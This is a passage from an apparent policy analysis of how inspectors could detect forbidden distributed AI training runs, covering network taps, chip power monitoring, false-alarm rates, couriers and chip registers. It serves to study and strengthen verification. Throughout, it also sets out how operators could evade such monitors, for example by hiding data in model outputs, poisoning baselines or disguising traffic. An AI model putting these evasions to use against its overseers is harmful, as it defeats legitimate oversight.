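Rahman is much more pessimistic, rating the monitoring of traffic by internet providers "very low" in effectiveness as a countermeasure to distributed training, whether by states or private developers, and recommending against it. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so providers could look only at its volume and routing. A small site's 40 megabits per second would fit within an ordinary household connection, and its operator could reshape that traffic into almost any irregular pattern without slowing the chips. A regulator who found one such site might still be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run. Rahman says that more research is needed but that the problem seems to favour the evader.

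The two pieces of work are connected through Aaron Scher, who supervised the experiment with four GPUs and gave extensive comments on the paper by Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their conclusions differ because Sarbakysh and Moskvin watched a link whose two ends they knew and which carried almost nothing except the job they were testing, whereas Rahman considers an internet provider that has to pick unknown sites out of millions of ordinary customers.

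A flow of 40 megabits per second between the two test servers would be five times the alert threshold, but on a household line it could look like someone uploading videos.

A 1-megabyte threshold therefore can't move from the inside of a cluster to the edge of a site. The table compares the DiLoCo bursts in the experiment with the permitted traffic at different places, using nacicankaya's estimates for the last two rows:

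| Where the verifier measures | Permitted traffic | Size of the bursts in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Between the test servers, text | 80 kbit/s | 15,000 to 20,000 times as large |
| Between the test servers, image peaks | 5.6 Mbit/s | 210 to 290 times as large |
| Edge of a block of 256 GPUs | 0.77 Gbit/s | About twice as large |
| Edge of a site with 200,000 GPUs | 600 Gbit/s | 0.2 to 0.3 per cent |

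At the large site, user traffic alone would be 75,000 times the threshold, so the alert would never stop. A bigger model would send bigger bursts than the one in the experiment, but even the 671-billion-parameter run's 43 gigabits per second is only 7 per cent of the total traffic.

Unlike Rahman's internet provider, the verifier at a network boundary knows which building she is watching and what the operator says it does there, but she has to watch links full of other traffic, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not. On a private fibre that links two campuses and carries no user traffic, her position is close to the experiment's, and a threshold based on the declared purpose could work well. On the campuses' internet connections, Rahman's pessimism seems about right unless the operator keeps to a fixed schedule.

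### Backups, datasets and new models

Companies also use private fibre links to copy data between sites, and some of this traffic looks a lot like a joint training run.

A nightly backup sends regular bursts of traffic between the same end points for years. The data flows mostly one way, whereas gradients are exchanged in both directions. But many companies have two sites back up to each other, so the traffic is large in both directions and starts at the same time at both ends, and the backups continue indefinitely. The verifier might still distinguish the two by size and timing. A backup varies with the amount of new data and starts at a set time, while a training update is the same size in every round and is sent when the training steps require it.

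Even a constant transfer size is weak evidence of synchronisation, because checkpoints are also constant in size. A permitted training run at one campus regularly saves these copies of the model and its training records in case a machine fails, and a careful operator stores them at another campus. For a 671-billion-parameter model, each checkpoint may be about 4 terabytes, and its timing follows the training steps. Only the direction of flow distinguishes this traffic from synchronisation, which runs both ways. If two campuses each have a permitted run and store each other's checkpoints, the checkpoint traffic also runs both ways.

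Training data also moves in large bursts. Fierce Network's *AI 'elephant flows' challenge networks, Backblaze data shows* reports on traffic at Backblaze, a cloud storage company. Its AI customers often rent GPUs for only four hours or a day, and must load their data, run the job and move the results out in that time. One GPU pulls in data at 8 to 10 gigabits per second, and a customer with 30 or 50 of them quickly reaches 100 to 400 gigabits per second. Some datasets are 10 petabytes or more, and moving one at 400 gigabits per second would take over two days. These transfers involve only a few addresses, as a joint run would.

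Normal traffic can also be unsteady. The share of Backblaze's traffic that came from large cloud companies and specialised AI clouds fell from 36.4 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 25.5 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, though it rose again in March. The company doesn't know whether the fall was due to the winter holidays or to customers having already loaded their data. A site's December traffic would have been a poor baseline for a verifier judging its traffic in February.

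Transfers of new model weights are easier to recognise because they go one way and are infrequent. But an operator may send a new model to ten sites on the same evening, so simultaneous traffic alone is weak evidence of a training run. A large outgoing transfer of weights could also be a theft. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth for this reason, so at least one company already has its own reason to watch these transfers.

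In most of these cases, the verifier would have to ask the operator what the data were and, if the operator keeps hash commitments, check the answer against them. She can use the traffic pattern to choose which transfers to ask about.

### Evidence from the chips

The verifier could also measure what the chips are doing and compare that with the traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggested measuring power draw and the bandwidth within and between servers to classify whether a chip is taking part in a large training run. They thought this might be one of the most effective methods if states needed verification soon, because it uses existing technology and needs only limited access. But they suspected that an operator could fool many such methods, for instance by training 20 per cent more slowly.

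Three studies from 2026 have tested this idea. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier. Against disguises it hadn't seen, it was right 92.2 per cent of the time on average, but only 43 per cent in the worst case. The readings come from software, so an operator that owns the chips could forge them unless the hardware prevents it.

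Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single H200 GPU. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, answering users and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models the classifier hadn't been trained on. The most recognisable sign of training was a brief dip in power during the weight update at the end of each step. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which reduced its speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The classifier detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but adding a rule for the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent.

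Both classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the work an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. The method found all 188 short training episodes hidden among answers to users, typically within 3 seconds. These tests used one GPU and a tiny model of 168 million parameters.

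Kimpson also shows how the method can fail without anyone noticing. The alarm threshold came from 340 five-second windows of permitted work. When Kimpson mixed in 18 windows of training, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden run entirely, and it raised no false alarms that might have warned the verifier. The same could happen with traffic if two campuses are already training together when the verifier records what is normal for their link, because the exchange would become part of the normal pattern.

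None of the three studies measured traffic between sites. Their measurements can show that chips are training, which is enough to reveal a violation if a campus has declared that it only answers users. But if the agreement lets each campus train its own model below a cap, the chips at both will look like they are training whether or not they are working on the same run, and only traffic on the link between them can show which is the case. Combining chip measurements with link traffic might give the most useful evidence. In basic DiLoCo, the chips wait while the update is in transit, so if chips at both campuses paused whenever the link was busy, a joint run would be a likely explanation.

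The drawback of probes on power cables is that the verifier would have to go back into the halls, which a network boundary mostly lets her avoid.

### False alarms

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. No one has published error rates for recognising a joint run from traffic between sites, so the following example uses those of Rahman and Tajdari's chip classifier, which caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. A test based on traffic at a site's edge would probably be less accurate.

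Suppose the verifier watches 10,000 links, of which 10 carry a forbidden run. She would catch all 10, give or take one, but would also flag about 306 of the 9,990 innocent links. If $p$ is the share of links with a forbidden run, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged link really carries a run is

$$\frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.989 \times 0.001}{0.989 \times 0.001 + 0.0306 \times 0.999} \approx 0.031$$

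or about 1 in 32. In Rahman and Tajdari's own tests, more than 97 per cent of the alarms were correct. The difference arises because well over half of their runs were training, while here only one link in a thousand is in violation. If the operators disguised their traffic as successfully as the worst case in those tests, she would catch about four runs and still have 306 false alarms.

Inspectors would need almost 16 years to visit all the flagged links at the INF treaty's early rate of 20 short-notice inspections a year. The false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of about 30, to about 0.1 per cent, for half of the alarms to be correct.

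Repeating the same test doesn't help much, because two sites that back up to each other will look suspicious every week. She can investigate such a link once and note the explanation, though the operator could later use the link for something else. A different kind of test helps more. If it had the same error rates but its errors were independent of the first test's, applying it to the flagged links would leave about 9 false alarms beside the 10 real runs. A probe on the chips' power supply might come close to that independence, since a backup whose traffic resembles training shouldn't make the chips draw power as they do in training.

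She can also require the evidence to last. Kimpson's monitor checks a new window every second and raises an alarm only if three out of five consecutive windows look wrong. With this rule, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but it would imply nearly 23,000 false alarms an hour across a site with 200,000 GPUs. Probes on 200 randomly chosen GPUs would produce about 23 an hour, so she would have to ignore isolated alarms. If most of the 200 raised alarms at once, for days, the operator would find it much harder to blame chance.

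## What a network boundary misses

Taps and traffic analysis help only if a forbidden run sends data over a link that the verifier watches. An operator can train at a single site, so that no data has to move between sites, or have someone physically carry the data out. It can also spread the run over small sites that the verifier doesn't know about.

### Training inside a single site

Suppose a campus with 100,000 H100 chips has declared that it only answers users. If the chips work at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, takes

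$$\frac{10^{24}}{100{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 25{,}000\ \text{seconds}$$

or about seven hours. The operator could do it overnight, when fewer users are asking questions. The gradients never leave the campus, so the taps at its edge record nothing unusual.

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway device doesn't directly prevent hidden work inside a site, though it should make the results hard to get out. In their worst-case estimate, the hidden capacity is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a finished 1-terabyte model in under three days. Some results are much smaller. An operator who only wanted to tell colleagues outside whether an experiment had worked could fake hardware failures and choose where each answer breaks off. That would carry about 1 kilobit a day, roughly one sentence.

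The verifier therefore has to go inside and count the chips. At a small site, the count may be enough to rule out a forbidden run. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s working alone would need five years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, and 1,000 would need 29 days. At a large campus, she can learn from the count only that a forbidden run was possible, so she also has to measure what the chips are doing.

A power meter can catch some of what a network boundary misses. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test that looks for the regular pattern of training steps in the power drawn by a site that is supposed to be answering users. It uses a Viterbi detector, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden states behind a noisy signal. The test is also "anytime-valid", so the verifier can check the result as often as she likes without raising the overall risk of a false alarm.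 It caught most disguised runs within a day. With the best disguise, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but training an equally good model took 93 per cent more computing.

A day may be too long for the campus in the example. Even if its training run used 93 per cent more computing, it would finish in less than 14 hours. The meter suits higher thresholds better. At $10^{26}$ FLOP, the level at which California's SB 53 applies, the same campus would have to train for 29 days.

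### Carrying the data by hand

In March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Huang and Lin (2025), in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, report that the drives contained 80 terabytes of training data, which the engineers loaded onto about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. Their company had decided that sending the data over the internet could take months. The engineers had packed all the drives in one piece of luggage on an earlier trip, but split them up this time to avoid suspicion at customs. They later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the trained model's parameters. Malaysia's government said it was checking such reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

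If a courier delivered 80 terabytes every day, the average data rate would be

$$\frac{80 \times 10^{12} \times 8\ \text{bits}}{86{,}400\ \text{s}} \approx 7.4\ \text{Gbit/s}$$

That is more than Google DeepMind used to train a model across four regions. But the data arrives only once a day, which rules out conventional training, because a run that has to exchange gradients at every step would complete one step a day.

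Low-communication training tolerates delay better, but a day between deliveries is still a long time. At 10 seconds per step, each site would train alone for 8,640 steps. A large model would lose about 20 per cent of the computing by Rahman's formula, but the formula rests on experiments with much shorter intervals. In one experiment that Scher and Thiergart cite, a model with 1.1 billion parameters already did slightly worse than normal with 125 steps between exchanges, and worse still with 500. The real loss after 8,640 steps could easily be larger than 20 per cent. A courier between two buildings ten minutes apart would be a more serious problem, because he could swap drives every 83 minutes, the time 500 steps take.

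A day's delay barely affects some kinds of work. An operator that trains several specialised models separately and merges them at the end needs only one delivery. Another could use a distant campus to write synthetic text for a later training run. At the rate assumed earlier for reinforcement learning, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 26 terabytes of bare tokens a day, a third of what the engineers took to Malaysia. Scher and Thiergart warn that producing such text could one day take up most of the computing in a training run. If it does, most of the work on a forbidden model could happen at a site that exchanges data with the others only by suitcases of drives. Reinforcement learning is harder to run this way, because attempts from yesterday's version of the model are less useful for improving today's.

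The remedy is a guarded exit, and the guards would have to be much stricter than the missile inspectors at Votkinsk. One uncompressed update of a 671-billion-parameter model is 1.342 terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. After 73-fold compression, it is 18 gigabytes and fits on a phone. Guards would have to search people, which the chemical weapons rules don't allow. It might be simpler to ban all storage devices from leaving, with phones left at the gate and broken drives shredded on site in front of an inspector. If both campuses are declared, guards can look for a drive both when it leaves one and when it arrives at the other.

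### Many small sites on ordinary internet connections

A run split across many small sites sends data over links between them, but the verifier has no taps on those links. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and think a state could probably hide one. Twenty such sites would have as many chips as the 100,000-chip campus. Scher and Thiergart add that a state intent on cheating could afford to split the run even if that made it 30 per cent more expensive.

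The runs Rahman simulates need far fewer chips because they can last up to two years. The cheapest way to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP over connections of 100 megabits per second uses 544 chips at 34 sites. Two sites with 16 H100s each are enough to pass $10^{24}$ FLOP.

Following the chips is easier than looking for the sites. Scher and Thiergart point out that fewer than 20 factories make the chips that matter for AI, so an inspector could record the chips as they leave the production line. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) likewise proposes monitoring the relevant factories and registering all powerful AI chips in a database run by an international body.

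Such a register has to be extremely accurate. If a country has 5 million AI chips and inspectors can account for 99.9 per cent of them, the missing 5,000 are enough for nine of Rahman's 544-chip runs at once. Chips sold before the register began are the hardest to trace. Scher and colleagues would look for them using sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work and inspections. They would then prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility.

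Rented chips need a different kind of accounting, because the customer never owns them. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the legal threshold. A customer could still divide the work among several providers, so the providers would have to compare totals.

### What a fence misses

A site with guards and no taps has the opposite weakness. As in the two-campus example, everything inspectors find at one campus can be consistent with a declared run just below the cap, even if a partner elsewhere is doing an equal share. A single leased wavelength could send a 1.342-terabyte update to the partner in 13 seconds, and searching bags would not detect it.

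Even if the verifier counted every chip in the country, it would still need to know which chips had worked together, because the total would be far above what the cap on a single run allows.

The taps, in turn, depend on inspectors and guards to maintain an air gap around the chips, so that data can leave only through the monitored links. Cankaya and colleagues mention that data could cross the gap through radio signals, power lines or heat, but they leave these problems to others.

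### Rahman's ratings of countermeasures

Rahman rates six ways of stopping a secret distributed training run, first against private groups and then against states. "Burden" means the burden on everyone who isn't training in secret.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
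| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These are mostly Rahman's judgements and not results of the simulation. Nothing on the list rates "high" against a state.

Rahman favours a chip register because a distributed run wastes computing and therefore needs more chips than a run at one site. With location checks, each chip would also answer signals from servers whose positions the authorities know. A reply can't travel faster than light, so its delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. If many chips stopped replying, that would be a warning. Today's chips can't perform these location checks, though, and many can't be upgraded to do so. An operator could also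 mix old, unregistered chips with new ones in the same run.

The memory threshold closes a gap in rules that count only computing power. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips compute about as fast as 16 H100s but have more than three times the memory, so a site using A100s can hold a larger model. According to Rahman, counting memory as well would reduce the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An operator would then need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a $10^{25}$ FLOP model would cost about 50 per cent more. The extra cost alone is unlikely to stop anyone who can spend $30 million. Rahman considers the extra sites more important, since they require more purchases, buildings and staff.

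More staff means more potential whistleblowers. If each person involved had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the run, the chance of at least one report would be 63 per cent with 100 people and 99 per cent with 500. Rahman's model for a whistleblower reward programme is that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips.

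Rahman's argument is convincing for runs with hundreds or thousands of sites. It is weaker for the run with 34 sites, because each site would hold only a couple of servers and five technicians could probably install them all. If each technician had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would is about 5 per cent. Baker and colleagues likewise say that how well such programmes work depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. States can choose loyal staff and punish the disloyal, and a foreign reward programme can't easily reach people inside the country. A programme's main attraction is that it could start right away. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers says that whistleblower protections need no technical research, although it is discussing limits on AI research, not on training.

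A challenge inspection of one site could reveal the whole network, since the machines there must have the addresses they send updates to. But an operator can route its updates through intermediaries, so those addresses may lead only to a rented server. Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time, because methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo keep working when some sites disappear.

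Rahman also wants investigators to track spending. In the simulation, the hardware for a secret run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B costs about $441 million, and a private company in a market economy would struggle to hide purchases of that size. States can hide such spending in a military budget, which helps explain why so many of the ratings are lower against them.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, which presents Rahman's work to a wider audience, claims that the methods together make it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such an operation secret. That seems reasonable for a private group but less so for a state, which could falsify the register, intimidate the staff and delay the inspectors, so the methods might all fail together.

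### What taps can do that internet providers can't

Rahman's lowest rating is for monitoring by internet providers. Defenders of network boundaries can fairly reply that the verifier at a large declared site is in a much stronger position, because she controls the equipment on its links and the operator has agreed to account for what it sends. A provider that notices 40 megabits per second of encrypted data on a home connection has no right to ask what it is, whereas the verifier can demand the data behind any hash. She therefore doesn't have to recognise a training run by its traffic pattern, and the operator must still explain any data it sends through an intermediary.

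A network boundary works well for large flows of data but can miss small ones. An operator can hide data in the small variations between an AI model's answers, which account for most of the 40 megabits per second of hidden capacity. A 671-billion-parameter training run that synchronises every 500 steps with 73-fold compression averages only 29 megabits per second, so its updates could leave the site this way. Updates could enter even more easily, because Cankaya and colleagues put no limit on data hidden in users' questions.

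In practice the operator could hide less data than this, because the estimate assumes that all 200,000 GPUs are answering users at full speed. GPUs that are training produce no answers to hide data in. If half of them were training, the hidden capacity would fall to about 20 megabits per second, and the sites could exchange updates only about every 740 steps, which might still be often enough to be useful. Cankaya and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as reruns become more exact, and note that DeepSeek has released software that makes a large model's output fully reproducible.

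The reply doesn't apply to undeclared sites, which Cankaya and colleagues leave out of their design. Baker and colleagues treat accounting for known data centres and finding hidden ones as separate tasks, and an agreement needs both. Taps at the declared sites still keep most of a country's registered chips out of a secret run, so the operator has to rely on chips it has hidden.

### Fence, network boundary or both

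The table applies each kind of perimeter to the four test cases. "Fence" means guarded exits, a chip count and regular visits. "Network boundary" means taps on the declared links, with no guards at the exits.

| Case | Fence only | Network boundary only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campus with several buildings | Finds the chips and can stop drives at the gate; misses partners reached by fibre | Can expose partners reached by fibre; misses training inside and drives carried out | Covers both routes out; still needs power meters to show whether the chips are training |
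| A hall shared by several companies | Can reveal cables between cages, but encloses every tenant | Follows one tenant's racks; misses drives and chips moved to another cage | Works if the other tenants accept searches at the door |
| Two distant campuses joined by a leased wavelength | Sees two separate sites | Sees the link and can demand an account of its traffic; misses couriers | Covers the link and the couriers; an undeclared fibre remains possible |
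| Dozens of small rooms on ordinary internet lines | Works only for rooms that inspectors have found, and guarding them all is impractical | Works only for rooms that inspectors have found | Little better than either alone; needs a chip register |

The combination adds most for the two distant campuses. If the verifier had to choose there, taps would be the better purchase, because conventional training needs data faster than a courier can deliver it, and relying on couriers would probably reduce the quality of even a low-communication run considerably. At a single campus that has promised not to train at all, counting the chips and installing power meters would be better first steps than spending money on taps. For the small rooms, a more accurate chip register would help more than extra guards or taps.
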